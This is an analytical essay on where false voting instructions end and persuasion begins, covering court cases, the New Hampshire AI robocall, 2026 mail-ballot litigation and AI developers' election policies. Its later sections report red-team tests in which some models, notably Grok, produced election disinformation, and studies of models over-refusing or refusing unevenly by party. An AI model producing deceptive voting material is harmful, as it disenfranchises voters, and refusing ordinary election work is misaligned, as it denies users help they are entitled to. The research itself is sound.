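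Researchers at the University of Maryland have built VIOLETS, a chatbot that draws only on information from Maryland's state election board and Montgomery County's and must cite one of them for every answer (Scriber, 2026, *Before the Ballot Box, a Ballot Bot?*). This should make it less likely to apply another state's rules. Poll workers mark ballots in North Carolina, for example, but not in Maryland, so a warning about such marks can mean different things in the two states. In late October 2026 the team was still testing how people who used VIOLETS compared with people who read the same information on official websites.

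## Where does a false instruction shade into persuasion?

A false instruction interferes with a vote that someone has already decided to cast, while persuasion changes the decision. Australia's High Court made this distinction in 1981, and it works well for ordinary cases such as a wrong polling place (a false instruction) or a lie about a candidate's record (persuasion). It is harder to apply to messages that discourage people from voting at all, present party advice as an official instruction, or describe a rule still in dispute in the courts.

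### Casting a vote and choosing a candidate

In *Evans v Crichton-Browne* (1981), petitioners challenged election results over Liberal Party advertisements they said were untrue. Australian law then banned incorrect statements likely to mislead an elector "in or in relation to the casting of his vote". The High Court held that this phrase covers only the recording of a political judgment, not the forming of one, so the ban did not apply to lies that change a person's choice of candidate.

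The Federal Court of Australia's *Garbett v Liu* (2019) quotes the High Court's examples of statements that the law might forbid:

- an advertisement telling people to mark the ballot in a way that makes it invalid;
- a wrong time or place for voting, which makes someone arrive too late; and
- advice to supporters of one party to vote for a candidate who really belongs to a rival party.

A voter who follows the advice about the rival's candidate still casts a valid ballot, but it does not express the choice the voter had made. The High Court therefore put this advice in the same category as directions to the wrong polling place.

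Parliament briefly went further. In 1983 it banned untrue and misleading election advertisements of every kind, then repealed the ban a year later.

The 2019 case concerned signs in Chinese at polling places in two Melbourne electorates. One version said "The correct way to vote" and told people to put 1 next to the Liberal Party candidate and number the other boxes in order. Australians rank candidates by numbering them, so the instruction to number the boxes was accurate. The signs were purple and white, like those of the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), which runs federal elections. Simon Frost, the party official who authorized them, admitted in court that he had intended them to look like AEC signs.

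The winning candidates and the AEC argued that the signs merely encouraged people to vote Liberal. The judges accepted this for any sign that stood apart from AEC material, because readers would take "correct" as a party praising itself. The same sign beside an AEC banner conveyed that only a Liberal vote was valid and that the commission had instructed voters to cast one. Both statements concerned the casting of a vote, because neither had anything to do with political choice. The judges found that signs had stood close enough to AEC material to mislead voters at at least 16 of the 42 polling places in one electorate and at least 11 of the 37 in the other.

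The judges found an older example in the parliamentary record for 1911. A card in a state election had shown a ballot marked for one candidate, with the warning "Unless you mark your paper as above it will be void." A member of Parliament named Wise said nobody would have objected to "If you wish to vote for Craven, mark your ballot papers thus". Because of the "if", Wise's version instructs only voters who have chosen Craven, whereas the card told all voters that a ballot marked any other way would not count.

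Some voters may have read the signs only as official encouragement to vote Liberal, and the judges left open whether that was unlawful. They thought that impersonating the election agency in this way might be a trick rather than political debate, but they suspected that only the High Court could extend the law to cover it.

Both winners kept their seats. The closer race was decided by 1,090 votes, so at least 546 people would have had to vote differently to change the result, and the judges thought the signs could have affected only a handful. In *Garbett v Liu (No 2)* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia also declined to report Frost to the government, because nobody had properly examined what he knew and intended. The election analyst Kevin Bonham argued that the outcome showed how poorly the law deals with fake official signs. The Australian Electoral Commission's later fact sheet, *Purple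 campaign signage*, urges campaigners to avoid purple, but it isn't binding.

### What the line leaves out

Australia's High Court distinguished recording a vote from deciding whom to vote for. It had little reason to discuss deciding whether to vote, because voting is compulsory there. In the United States, people may lawfully choose not to vote and urge others to do the same. A threat about arrests at the polls doesn't mislead people about how to vote or whom to choose, so the court's distinction doesn't clearly show whether such a threat is a false instruction or persuasion.

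The line may also leave out registration. The High Court said that "casting" covers obtaining a ballot paper, marking it and putting it in the box, but not the whole conduct of an election. A false registration deadline can keep a person from voting just as a false election date can, but those words might not cover it.

One way to adapt the line to American elections is to ask whether someone who believed the message but was determined to vote could still do so. Someone who thinks the election is on Wednesday will miss it, while someone who thinks police are waiting at the polls can still go there and cast a valid ballot. Both messages may do serious harm, but the one about police prevents voting only if it persuades people to stay away.

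### "Save your vote" in New Hampshire

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary on January 23, 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded call that used AI to imitate President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election" and said their votes would make a difference in November, not in Tuesday's primary.

Taken literally, the word "save" implied that voting in the primary would use up a person's vote for November, though the call never said this and gave no false date. Even a determined voter who believed it would have skipped the primary, so on this reading the call was a false instruction.

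The call can also be understood as tactical advice. Its message was that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans. Biden was not on the primary ballot, because the national party wanted another state to vote first, so a listener could believe that he wanted supporters to stay away. A real politician may give that advice. The fake voice misled listeners about who was speaking, but it is doubtful whether the call made a factual claim about voting, as the working test requires.

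Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted to commissioning the call and said he did it to warn people about AI. New Hampshire charged him with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate. The state's law covers misleading grounds for not voting as well as false ones, so prosecutors could rely on what the call implied. The defense argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had not recognized it.

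A jury acquitted Kramer of every charge in June 2025. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so the acquittal may have rested on the wording, on Kramer's intent or on the status of the primary. It didn't establish that telling people to "save" their votes is lawful.

The civil penalties were much easier to impose because they were for breaches of caller ID rules. The number shown on recipients' phones belonged to someone else, which was easier to prove than what "save" meant. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone companies, fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

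### Jokes that some readers believe

On Election Day in 2016, the comedian Kristina Wong posted a video telling Donald Trump's supporters to skip the lines and vote by text, or to vote the next day. Douglass Mackey had posted much the same false instruction aimed at Clinton supporters a week earlier, and prosecutors charged him but not Wong.

Both speakers presumably knew their instructions were false, so only intent separates a joke from a deception. The words alone may not reveal the sender's intent, but it helps to know whether the message copied a campaign's branding and what they did when people began to believe it.

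Courts also have to decide which voters the law protects. In *Garbett*, the Federal Court of Australia held that it protects any voter who has a real chance of being misled, even one who is "unintelligent, or gullible, or naïve". On its own, this rule would forbid most jokes about election dates, because someone may believe them. But the judges added that a message is usually lawful if a reasonable person would understand it correctly. The exception is a message likely to mislead people with a particular vulnerability, especially if the sender targeted them.

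Australian law does not require the prosecution to prove that a defendant intended to mislead, but defendants can escape conviction by proving that they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that a message was likely to mislead. That defense would help a comedian who posted an obvious joke, but it would help much less if the comedian left the post up after confused fans asked whether they could really vote by text.

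A joke can also lose the context that made it obvious. If someone copies the text of Wong's post into a neighborhood group without a name or video, new readers see only a false instruction. A platform could justifiably remove the copy and leave the original up.

### Forecasts and warnings

"The lines will be hours long tomorrow" may keep people at home, but it is a forecast, so nobody can prove it false from an official calendar when it is posted. It may even help voters by encouraging them to go early. The same is true of a prediction that bad weather will make it hard to reach the polls.

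"The line at Lincoln School is four hours long" is a claim about the present that someone at the school can check. If it is a lie, the sender may intend to keep people from voting, but it doesn't misstate any voting rule, and a voter who goes anyway will find a shorter one. The working test therefore excludes it, although X and YouTube may act on it under their broader rules against discouraging voters.

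A small change can turn the forecast into a false claim about voting procedure. Suppose the message adds, "If you haven't reached the front by 7 p.m., they will send you home." That is false in a state where anyone in line at closing time may still vote, and it could lead a determined voter to leave a line they had a right to stay in.

Threats are harder to classify because they often combine a prediction with a claim about the law. Michigan's judges split over whether a warning about debt collectors concerned voting procedure. A separate rule against false threats would be clearer than stretching the word "procedure" to cover them. That rule should require a false statement, because accurate warnings can also frighten people. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, federal prosecutors told county officials in California to set aside and verify ballots that they suspected came from noncitizens,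 according to Review Board's *The Midterms Are Being Fought in the Rumor Mill* (2026). A post telling naturalized citizens that the government might question their ballots could have discouraged some of them from voting, even though the demand it described was real.

### An "official" guide for independents

Before the same election, some Arizonans received a text message with a guide labelled the "official independent voter guide of 2026". Every candidate in the guide was a Republican, according to KJZZ's *Who is sending misleading text messages to Arizona voters?* (2026). Nearly 35% of the state's electorate is registered without a party.

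The message gave no date, place, method or eligibility rule, so it does not meet the working test. It used a misleading label to make ordinary campaign advice look neutral. The word "official" might suggest that an election office had approved the list, but unlike the purple signs in Melbourne, the message did not copy any agency's name or design. It also did not tell voters that their ballots would count only if they chose the listed candidates.

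The High Court's example of the rival's candidate makes this case harder to decide than it looks. Suppose a woman has decided to vote only for independents and copies the names from the guide. She will cast valid votes for Republicans instead. The guide would be a false instruction if it presented its candidates as independents, but "independent voter guide" can also mean a guide for independent voters, or one written by somebody independent. The ballot would also list each candidate's party.

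A second text concerned the Democratic candidate for state schools superintendent. It carried KJZZ's logo and a headline from the station's website, but somebody had added the word "illegal" to the headline. The original article reported only that the candidate's opponent had filed a complaint. The text was false about both the candidate and what the station had published. It might have changed the minds of people who believed it, but they would still have known how to vote.

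KJZZ could not find out who sent either message. Arizona exempts text messages from its rule that campaign material must name whoever paid for it. Ending that exemption would deal with the voter guide better than a ban on false voting information would. Readers would see from the sponsor's name why the list contained only Republicans, and no official would have to rule on what "independent" means.

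### Sincere rumors

The 2026 rumor that a poll worker's mark disqualifies a ballot is clearly about voting procedure, and as a general claim it is false. According to an Associated Press fact check carried by myMotherLode (2026), election workers in many North Carolina counties write "P" on provisional ballots or "A" on absentee ones so they can identify any that someone puts into a tabulator instead of an envelope. In Illinois, workers initial ballots before handing them out.

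A person who passed on the rumor to protect friends met neither the knowledge nor the intent requirement of the working test. The right response is to correct the rumor, because an Illinois voter who refused an initialed ballot would be refusing a normal ballot.

The rumor was easy to believe because poll workers do write on ballots, the practice differs from place to place, and experts do tell voters to avoid making stray marks of their own. A flat denial would have been careless because what a mark means depends on local rules, so the fact check advised voters to look up the rules in their district. It also quoted an election expert who suggested asking the poll worker what a mark was for.

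Other rumors that season mixed a mistake about procedure with an accusation. In a video from California, a man warned voters to be careful how they placed their ballots in the envelope, because a hole punched in it could reveal a vote for the Democratic candidate for governor. The advice was harmless, and state officials said worried voters could insert the ballot so that nothing showed through the hole. But a popular post used the video as proof that California was "rigging elections". The holes help blind voters find where to sign and let workers check that an envelope is empty.

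In New York City, a woman complained that half the candidates were missing from one of her two ballot pages. No conservative candidates were running in the judicial races on that page. She was accusing officials of a trick, not giving an instruction, but a viewer who believed her might have thrown the page away and lost a vote in those races. A platform could correct her mistake about the ballot without deciding whether she was entitled to distrust the people who printed it.

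### Rules that courts are still deciding

A message can be hard to classify even when everyone understands its words, because the law may be unsettled. Mississippi's grace period for late-arriving mail ballots was in dispute for two years. The Republican National Committee sued in 2024, arguing that Congress had set a single day for both casting and receiving ballots. A trial judge ruled for Mississippi, but later that year the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the Republicans.

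The Supreme Court reversed that decision on June 29, 2026, in *Watson v. Republican National Committee*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that an "election" has always meant the voters' choice of a candidate, and that voters have made their choice once they have voted. She also noted that a federal law on military and overseas voters repeatedly refers to state deadlines for receiving ballots. Those references would make little sense if Congress had already set a national deadline.

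A volunteer who wrote in a 2025 voter guide that federal law required mail ballots in Mississippi to arrive by Election Day would have been repeating the view of the highest court that had ruled on the question. After the Supreme Court ruled on June 29, 2026, that statement was false. It had arguably always been false, because the Court was interpreting existing statutes, not making a new rule, but the volunteer could not have known this in 2025. A sender who reprinted the guide in October 2026 after reading about the ruling could not claim the same ignorance.

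Throughout the case, a safer wording was "Mail your ballot early enough to arrive by Election Day," which is good advice whichever side wins. "Ballots must arrive by Election Day" is a claim about the law, and it could persuade someone with a completed ballot on the Monday before the election that it was too late to mail it.

National statements about the ruling can also mislead. The Supreme Court counted roughly 30 states that accept at least some mail ballots after Election Day. R Street Institute's *What the Watson v. Republican National Committee Decision Means* (2026) refers to Mississippi and 13 other states. The larger number probably includes states that give extra time only to some voters, such as soldiers overseas. In such a state, "Late ballots still count" could be true for those soldiers but false for voters who don't get the extra time.

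The ruling at least kept existing rules in place, and AP's *Supreme Court rules states can count late arriving mailed ballots* (2026) noted that this spared officials from changing them a few months before the midterms. The fight over the Postal Service had the opposite effect.

### Five months of orders about mail ballots

In March 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Postal Service to carry ballots only for states that sent it lists of their mail voters and met other requirements, according to *US Postal Service cannot carry out Trump order on mail ballot delivery* (Sneed, 2026). States and voting rights groups argued that the Constitution leaves such rules to the states and Congress.

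*In blow to Trump, Supreme Court blocks mail ballot restrictions* (Nissenbaum, 2026) calls what followed a "frenzied, monthslong legal battle". The table shows whether the Postal Service could lawfully enforce the restrictions at each stage. Judge Talwani sits in Boston and Judge Sullivan in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Could the Postal Service enforce the restrictions? |
|---|---|---|
| June | Talwani blocked the order in 23 states | No, it had not yet issued a final rule |
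| July 1 | Sullivan blocked the plan nationwide | No |
| July 17 | An appeals court suspended Sullivan's ruling | No, it still had no final rule |
| August 11 | Talwani blocked the order nationwide | No |
| August 21 | The Postal Service issued its final rule | No, Talwani's August order still applied |
| August 24 | The Supreme Court lifted Talwani's June order | No, the August order still applied |
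| August 26 | Talwani withdrew the August order, and the government published the rule | Apparently yes |
| August 27 | Talwani blocked the rule's key provisions for 14 days | No |
| September 4 | Talwani blocked the rule for the 2026 election | No |
| September 14 | The Supreme Court left that block in place | No |

The courts often disagreed about timing, not about whether the restrictions were lawful. The Supreme Court voted six to three to lift the June order, finding that the states had sued too early, according to Hindustan Times' *US Supreme Court blocks President Trump's mail-in ballot curbs* (2026). The justices warned that this did not make every step the government took lawful, adding that "time will tell", as National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges* (2026) reported. Similarly, the D.C. Circuit appeals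 court's July *Order* (2026) suspended Sullivan's decision only while the government appealed.

A post might say, "The Postal Service will deliver your ballot only if your state puts you on a list." In April, it would have described a presidential order that nobody had yet carried out. On August 26, it would have been a fair summary of a published federal rule that apparently no court was blocking. By September 15, it was wrong about the November election. A person who posted it in August and forgot about it would have left a false claim about voting procedure online.

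In such cases, the verb can determine whether a claim is true. "The president has ordered the Postal Service to refuse some ballots" remained true after the courts blocked the order. "The Postal Service will refuse some ballots" was a prediction that turned out to be wrong. "The Postal Service is refusing ballots" would have been a false statement about current practice, and it might have persuaded someone not to return a ballot.

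The two sides also described the same rule differently. USPS (2026) told an appeals court that it had imposed "modest envelope-design and data-reporting standards". Talwani wrote that the states could not practically comply in time because most had already ordered their ballots (CBS News, *Judge temporarily blocks new Postal Service rules for mail voting*, 2026). Whether the standards were modest is a matter of judgment, but it is a fact that they did not apply to a ballot mailed on October 10.

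Talwani had already written on August 11 that the executive order was "presently causing confusion", according to KSL's *Judge blocks US Postal Service from restricting mail-in voting*. People online spread a claim that the head of the Postal Service had said he would block mail ballots. According to Review Board's summary, the fact-checking site Snopes found that this claim distorted the facts. Worried users told others to use drop boxes instead. In a county with drop boxes, nobody lost a vote by following that advice, even though the fear behind it was exaggerated.

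When the law is unsettled, a fair rule would therefore judge a message by the law on the day it was sent, allow for reasonable disagreement, and expect a correction once the courts have settled the point. A platform can correct older posts without accusing anyone of lying by attaching the current rule and its date to them.

### When the official answer is wrong

Moderators and researchers usually check a statement against an election office's website, which is sensible because the office normally knows its own rules. But an official answer is only evidence of the law and can be wrong.

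For example, commission staff in one Melbourne electorate declined to remove the purple signs after eight of the ten complaints described in court. The commission thought signs like these could not break the law on misleading voters. In 2020, the Federal Court of Australia called that view "mistaken", though not unreasonable. Anyone who had accepted the commission's reading would have judged the signs lawful.

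Official records can also be wrong. In *Kean v Kerby*, a dispute over an election in Ballarat, the High Court of Australia (1920) held that a validly enrolled person whose name was wrongly left off the roll did not have to apply again. A clerk who relied on the roll to tell that person "You are not entitled to vote" would have repeated the official record accurately but been wrong about the law.

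Officials can also publish a rule that a court has forbidden. In its August 21 notice, the Postal Service said its restrictions had taken effect that day. Two days later, Talwani pointed out that her August 11 order still stood and that the government had not appealed it, according to News From The States (2026). For several days, the official notice contradicted the rule in force. The contradiction continued after she withdrew that order. She had to issue new ones, including the September 4 injunction described by Just Security (2026), while the published rule remained in the government's official register.

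An official might lie, for example by posting a false closing time to keep a rival party's voters away. The working test covers this because it judges claims against the law. But a moderator who relies on the official website will mark the lie as true and may remove a correct post that contradicts it. When a voter, a news report or a court order contradicts an official page, someone needs to check the statute or the order itself.

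The test does not identify officials who take away votes by lawfully changing the rule. Suppose a legislature expects students to vote for its opponents, so it stops accepting student IDs at the polls. Once the law takes effect, an official notice saying "Student IDs are not valid" is true. A campus group that still tells students to bring them is spreading a procedural falsehood, even if it only wants them to vote.

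A court may later strike down a change to electoral rules. In *Rowe v Electoral Commissioner* in 2010, the High Court of Australia ruled four to three against an amendment that closed the electoral rolls earlier. Under the amendment, officials set aside applications made after the new deadline until the election was over. Until the ruling, people who relied on that deadline had correct information about what officials would do, but not about what the constitution allowed.

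Widening the definition of a procedural falsehood would not solve this problem. The harm comes from the rule, and an accurate notice at least lets students find another ID in time. People who think the rule is unfair can challenge it in court, vote against the legislators who passed it, or campaign to change it. They need to be free to say the law is wrong or unconstitutional, which is another reason to judge factual claims about the current rule separately from arguments about whether it should stand.

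## What should an AI system refuse to write?

An AI system should refuse to help someone who is trying to deceive voters about when, where or how to vote. If the user's purpose is unclear, the system can usually correct any false statement and help with the rest. A model can check a date against an official source, but it can rarely determine who is asking or what they will do with the text.

### What the developers forbid

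The table compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). SpaceXSI is the new name of xAI, which makes Grok.

| Company | Wording closest to a ban on false voting instructions | Names voting procedures? | Relevant exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts" | Yes | Disclosed parody, satire and fiction, in a rule on impersonation |
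| OpenAI | "election interference, or demobilization activities" | No | Case-by-case approval for particular partners |
| Google | "misleading claims related to governmental or democratic processes" | No | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic uses, or a large public benefit |
| SpaceXSI | General bans on fraud, forgery, impersonation and misleading others | No | None for elections |

Anthropic's rule clearly covers a message that gives the wrong polling place. But the same sentence covers misleading information about candidates, parties and policies, and campaigns often argue over whether an attack on a rival's tax plan is misleading. A separate clause forbids suppressing turnout "through deception or intimidation". That clause would cover the Detroit robocalls whether or not their claims about debt collection count as claims about voting procedures.

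OpenAI's policy does not define "demobilization". A false election date demobilizes voters, but so does a sincere call to boycott an election, which is lawful in the United States. Google's rule applies only to claims made "in order to deceive", so it excludes honest mistakes, but applying it would require guessing the user's motive. SpaceXSI's policy doesn't mention elections. Its ban on forgery could cover a fake county notice, while an unsigned text with the wrong date would fall only under its general instruction not to mislead.

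Meta forbids posting false voting dates on its social networks, but researchers have found no published election policy for its chatbot. Someone who posted a false voting date on Facebook would break that rule whether or not a chatbot wrote the post.

In February 2024, major technology companies signed a voluntary pact to take "reasonable precautions" against deceptive AI content, including content that gives voters false information about "when, where, and how they can lawfully vote" (Fortune, 2024). That wording is more specific than the current rules of OpenAI, Google or SpaceXSI.

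These policies cover what users may do, while a refusal rule covers which requests the model should decline, and the two can differ. In the Brennan Center's 2026 tests, Grok remarked that election disinformation was not a disallowed activity, then helped to produce it. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, described this in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. He thought Grok was relying on its published system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model), which listed forbidden activities but not election disinformation. Grok still complied in later runs without making the remark.

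OpenAI has a different rule for images. Since October 2026, its models have drawn a cartoon when asked for a picture that shows election interference or may discourage voting (OpenAI, *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). A cartoon of workers burning ballots is unlikely to pass as evidence of a crime, and the rule still allows political cartoons. But a cartoon flyer with the wrong election date can mislead a voter as easily as a photograph can. OpenAI says its bans on interference and demobilization still apply to cartoons, so the model has to check the words in a picture as well as change its style.

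### How often models complied in 2024

The largest test that included false voting instructions came from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024) gave 13 models 2,200 prompts from a set called DisElect. Half the prompts were about voting in 50 British towns, and half were about members of Parliament. They asked for news articles, social media profiles, posts and replies.

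The voting prompts used four false claims: that the voting date was changing to July 26, that people could vote at any polling station, and that fingerprints or library cards were valid voter ID. The models explicitly refused 6.8% of the voting prompts and 12.4% of the prompts about politicians. Only three of the 13 models refused more than a tenth of either set.

Models refused the easily checked falsehoods about voting less often than falsehoods about political figures. Williams and colleagues suggested that developers had done more safety training on political figures. The voting prompts also contained little sign of disinformation. Prompts for an article about a changed voting date didn't say that the change was invented, so a model that doesn't check the date has no reason to treat them differently from a local reporter's request. Of the 1,100 voting prompts, 100 were only for the profile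 of a left-wing or right-wing resident.

Many other responses avoided the task without openly refusing, for example by being more neutral than the prompt requested. Including these raises the figures to 28.2% for voting and 29.9% for politicians, which almost removes the difference. But most of the evasive or incoherent answers came from the five oldest models, so some were probably due to poor writing ability, not caution.

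The researchers also tested whether people could recognize the models' writing. In one experiment, 780 Londoners read material about a false change to a local election date. On average, they mistook the AI-written items for human writing 44% of the time, compared with 53% and 48% in two experiments about a politician. Passing as human matters less for false voting instructions than for fake public outrage, because a false polling-place notice has to look official rather than personal.

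*Attack of the Voice Clones* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2024) tested whether six tools would imitate the voices of eight politicians making five false statements. The tools produced convincing recordings in 193 of 240 tests, or 80%. One statement, used in 48 of the tests, told people not to vote because of bomb threats and said that officials were delaying the election. The overall rate does not show how often those 48 tests produced a convincing recording.

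In an earlier test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) gave 40 prompts to each of four image generators. The tools produced misleading images in 41% of the 160 runs and 59% of the 80 runs about voting. Most of the voting images showed supposed fraud or intimidation, such as ballots in a dumpster. A few could have misled people about where to vote, including one of a polling station with a "CLOSED" sign.

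### Results from 2026

Newer chatbots refuse more often, though the tests are not directly comparable. The Brennan Center asked major chatbots to draft 100 prompts for producing fake evidence of election conspiracies. Norden told Hendrix that most declined because the material would spread disinformation, but that Grok drafted all 100. When the researchers gave the prompts to AI tools for making images and other media, every tool produced at least some deceptive material. These requests concerned false claims of fraud, so the results do not show how the tools would handle a false voting date.

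*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reported that ChatGPT complied with eight of 18 requests (44.4%) for disinformation or censorship. They included requests for voter suppression material, fake news articles and a plan to drown out a labor strike online. The set is too small and too mixed to show how often ChatGPT complies with requests for voting falsehoods.

Anthropic reports much better results for its own models. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations that imitated the steps of an influence campaign, Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%.

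Including legitimate requests strengthens the test, because a model that refused everything would score only 50%. But the two groups also differed in subject, since the harmful requests included attempts to generate misinformation and the legitimate ones included requests for campaign content and civic resources. A harder test would use pairs of messages identical except for the date, so that the model could succeed only by finding out which date was right. Nobody seems to have published such a test of current models.

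### Six requests

The working test for disinformation has four parts: the message makes a factual claim about casting a vote, the claim conflicts with the rule in force, the person making it knows it is false, and that person intends to make people lose their vote. A model can often judge the first two. In the examples below, the election is on Tuesday, November 3, 2026, and the requests arrive in October.

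Suppose a user asks for a text message telling neighbors to vote on Wednesday, November 4, when the election is on Tuesday. The model can confirm that the date is wrong, but it can't tell whether the user has misread a calendar or wants people to miss the election. In either case, it can give the correct date and offer the same message with that date in it. This helps an honest volunteer without giving a deceiver anything useful. If the user has said that the aim is to keep a rival's supporters at home, the request meets all four parts of the test. The model should then refuse all help with it, including translating the message or choosing who receives it.

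A county employee might ask a model for a notice that flooding has moved a polling place to a library. Someone planning a hoax such as the Fulton County texts could send the same request, and the model can't confirm where the user works. It should check the county's website, and can write the notice if the site lists the move. If the site doesn't, the county may not have updated the page, as can happen in an emergency. The model can still draft a notice that includes the county's official lookup page and phone number, while telling the user that it couldn't confirm the new address. A dishonest user could delete the lookup page and phone number, but could also have written a two-sentence notice without help. The model should not send such a notice itself, or produce versions for hundreds of precincts, until someone has verified the sender.

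Developers could verify election offices in advance. OpenAI already offers state election authorities and registered makers of voting machines special access to its models for cyber defense. With a similar arrangement for public notices, an official would not have to prove on the morning of an election that a request is legitimate.

Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a campaign worker texts voters a false date. The text is false, but the novel doesn't tell its readers when to vote, so the scene doesn't meet the first part of the test. The model can't know whether the user will send the message to real voters, but it should write the scene, and it can set it in an invented county. If the user then asks for the message alone, with the name of a real county and the date of the coming election, the request is no longer for fiction. Anthropic's exception for fiction appears only in its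 impersonation rule, so a model that read the election rule too literally might refuse the scene.

A fact-checking group might ask a model for 500 false voting messages to train software that detects them. The model can't verify whether the messages will be used for that or sent to voters. It can help by using invented places or past elections and putting the correct rule beside each example. That makes the set much less useful for deception, though a detector trained on invented places may work less well on real ones. A group that needs realistic examples from the current election should apply to the developer for approval. OpenAI forbids using its models' output to train substitutes for its own services, but a small program that flags false dates probably doesn't count as one.

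A campaign group might ask an AI system for a leaflet arguing that the state constitution bars people on supervised release from voting, as the Minnesota Voters Alliance believes. The system can find the constitution, the statute and any court rulings, but it cannot settle a question the courts have left open or verify that the group is sincere. It should help write the argument, present it as the group's reading of the constitution, and suggest a sentence saying that the state currently lets these people vote. It should decline to turn the argument into a notice presented as coming from an election office, or into a message telling people on supervised release that the question is settled and they will commit a crime by voting.

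A community center asks an AI model to translate a 2024 voting guide into Spanish. The guide tells New Hampshire students to bring a student ID, which the state no longer accepts at the polls. The model can see the date and look up the current rule, but it can't tell whether the center plans to hand out the guide or needs it as a record. It should translate the guide accurately and add a separate note that the rule has changed. Silently updating the text would be wrong if a lawyer needed it as evidence. If the center plans to hand out the guide, the model should offer a version with the current rules.

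### When the model's correction is wrong

All these responses depend on the model finding the right rule. Most of the models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested gave Arizona's old deadline for fixing a ballot signature, so any of those models could have replaced the correct deadline in a notice with the old one. In the same study, 20% of DeepSeek's English answers relied on outdated information.

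Election schedules can also change after a model's training data ends. France called a snap election in the summer of 2024, but Claude's training data stopped in April, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model could not give the new dates. If Claude had judged a notice of the vote from memory, it might have treated a true announcement as a hoax.

Web search reduces this risk when the model uses it. Anthropic reports that in a test of more than 600 prompts about the 2026 midterms, Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. The examples it published are questions, such as who is running. A model may not search when asked to draft a text or translate a leaflet, even though an error there could reach many more people than a wrong answer to one voter. It should check any specific voting rule in a message meant for the public, show the user the official page, and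 say so when it can't find one.

### Deception at scale and the cost of refusing

AI has made some kinds of deception cheap and quick to produce. The fake Biden recording used in New Hampshire reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). A model can also adapt one lie to hundreds of towns and several languages, work that once required a team of writers with local knowledge.

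Nobody needs AI to write "The election is on Wednesday." The sender still needs phone numbers, a way to deliver the message, and recipients who believe it. Refusing to write a single short message therefore prevents little harm, but refusing to produce 5,000 localized versions or to send them may prevent a good deal. *Don't Panic Yet* argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections and that the predicted effects did not appear in 2024. One of its reasons is that mass persuasion is difficult. That reason applies less to a false polling place, which can keep people from voting without changing their political views.

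Refusing honest requests also does harm, and honest requests are probably far more common than deceptive ones. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 100,000 election requests are deceptive. A filter that blocks all 100 of those and 1% of the honest requests would wrongly block 999. This might still be worthwhile if each deceiver could reach thousands of voters and each honest user lost only a minute. It would be harder to justify if one of the blocked users were a county clerk with an hour left before the polls opened.

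In the DisElect test, models that refused harmful prompts also tended to refuse some of the 50 ordinary election questions. Williams and colleagues found that the models refused these because they lacked current information, not for safety reasons. Angwin and colleagues reported that Google once restricted which election queries its chatbot and AI search would answer.

Anthropic's experience in 2024 shows how a broad rule can create violations. Anthropic (2024) prohibited all use of Claude to promote a candidate, party or issue. Fewer than 1% of conversations on its website concerned elections, and Anthropic says a small share of those broke its rules, mainly through political campaigning. By April 2026 it was testing Claude on its willingness to create campaign content, so some of the users it counted as violators in 2024 may have been doing ordinary campaign work that it now accepts.

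Refusals can also favor one side. The three DisElect models that refused most often were much more likely to decline a request written for a right-wing persona than one written for a left-wing persona. They also refused more often to write false claims about Labour politicians than about Conservatives. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), a study of election predictions, reports that an older Claude model declined questions about Kamala Harris but not about Donald Trump. Voting dates are the same for every party, so developers can test for this bias by changing only the party in a request and checking whether the model's response stays the same.

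Satire is harder to handle. A comedian may want to tell a rival party's supporters to vote on Wednesday, as Kristina Wong did in 2016, and correcting the date would ruin the joke. The model can help if the text itself is obviously a joke, such as an invitation to vote by shouting into a mailbox. It should decline to write a plausible notice with a campaign's logo and a working phone number, even if the user calls it satire, because readers will not see that explanation. This will block a few deadpan jokes, which users can still write themselves.

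### Why a company's rule can differ from a criminal law

An AI developer, like a social media platform, can restrict more speech than a state can, and it does not have to prove what a user knew or intended. A refusal is also milder than the jail sentence a convicted speaker can face, because the user can still write the message without the model.

A developer should need stronger evidence for actions that affect the user more. To correct a false date, it needs to know only that the date is wrong. To refuse a whole task, it should have some sign of deception, such as a stated plan to mislead voters or a request to impersonate a county. Closing an account should require stronger evidence still, and the user should be able to appeal, as OpenAI allows.

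The objection to this freedom is that a few companies can limit a great deal of lawful speech. For example, suppose a city council candidate with no staff wants ChatGPT to write 300 slightly different texts saying "Vote for me on Tuesday." The texts would be true and lawful, but OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids segmented campaign messages even if a person reviews each one. OpenAI says that its limits on campaign uses give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

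The case for banning false voting dates does not justify a broader ban on AI-written campaign texts, which rests on a concern about automated persuasion. The broader ban would also hurt a small campaign more than a rich one, which can pay people to write its texts. Candidates can use another company's model, unless every large developer adopts the same restriction. A narrow rule against false voting instructions restricts candidates much less, because they can still criticize opponents, attack the election rules or urge a boycott.

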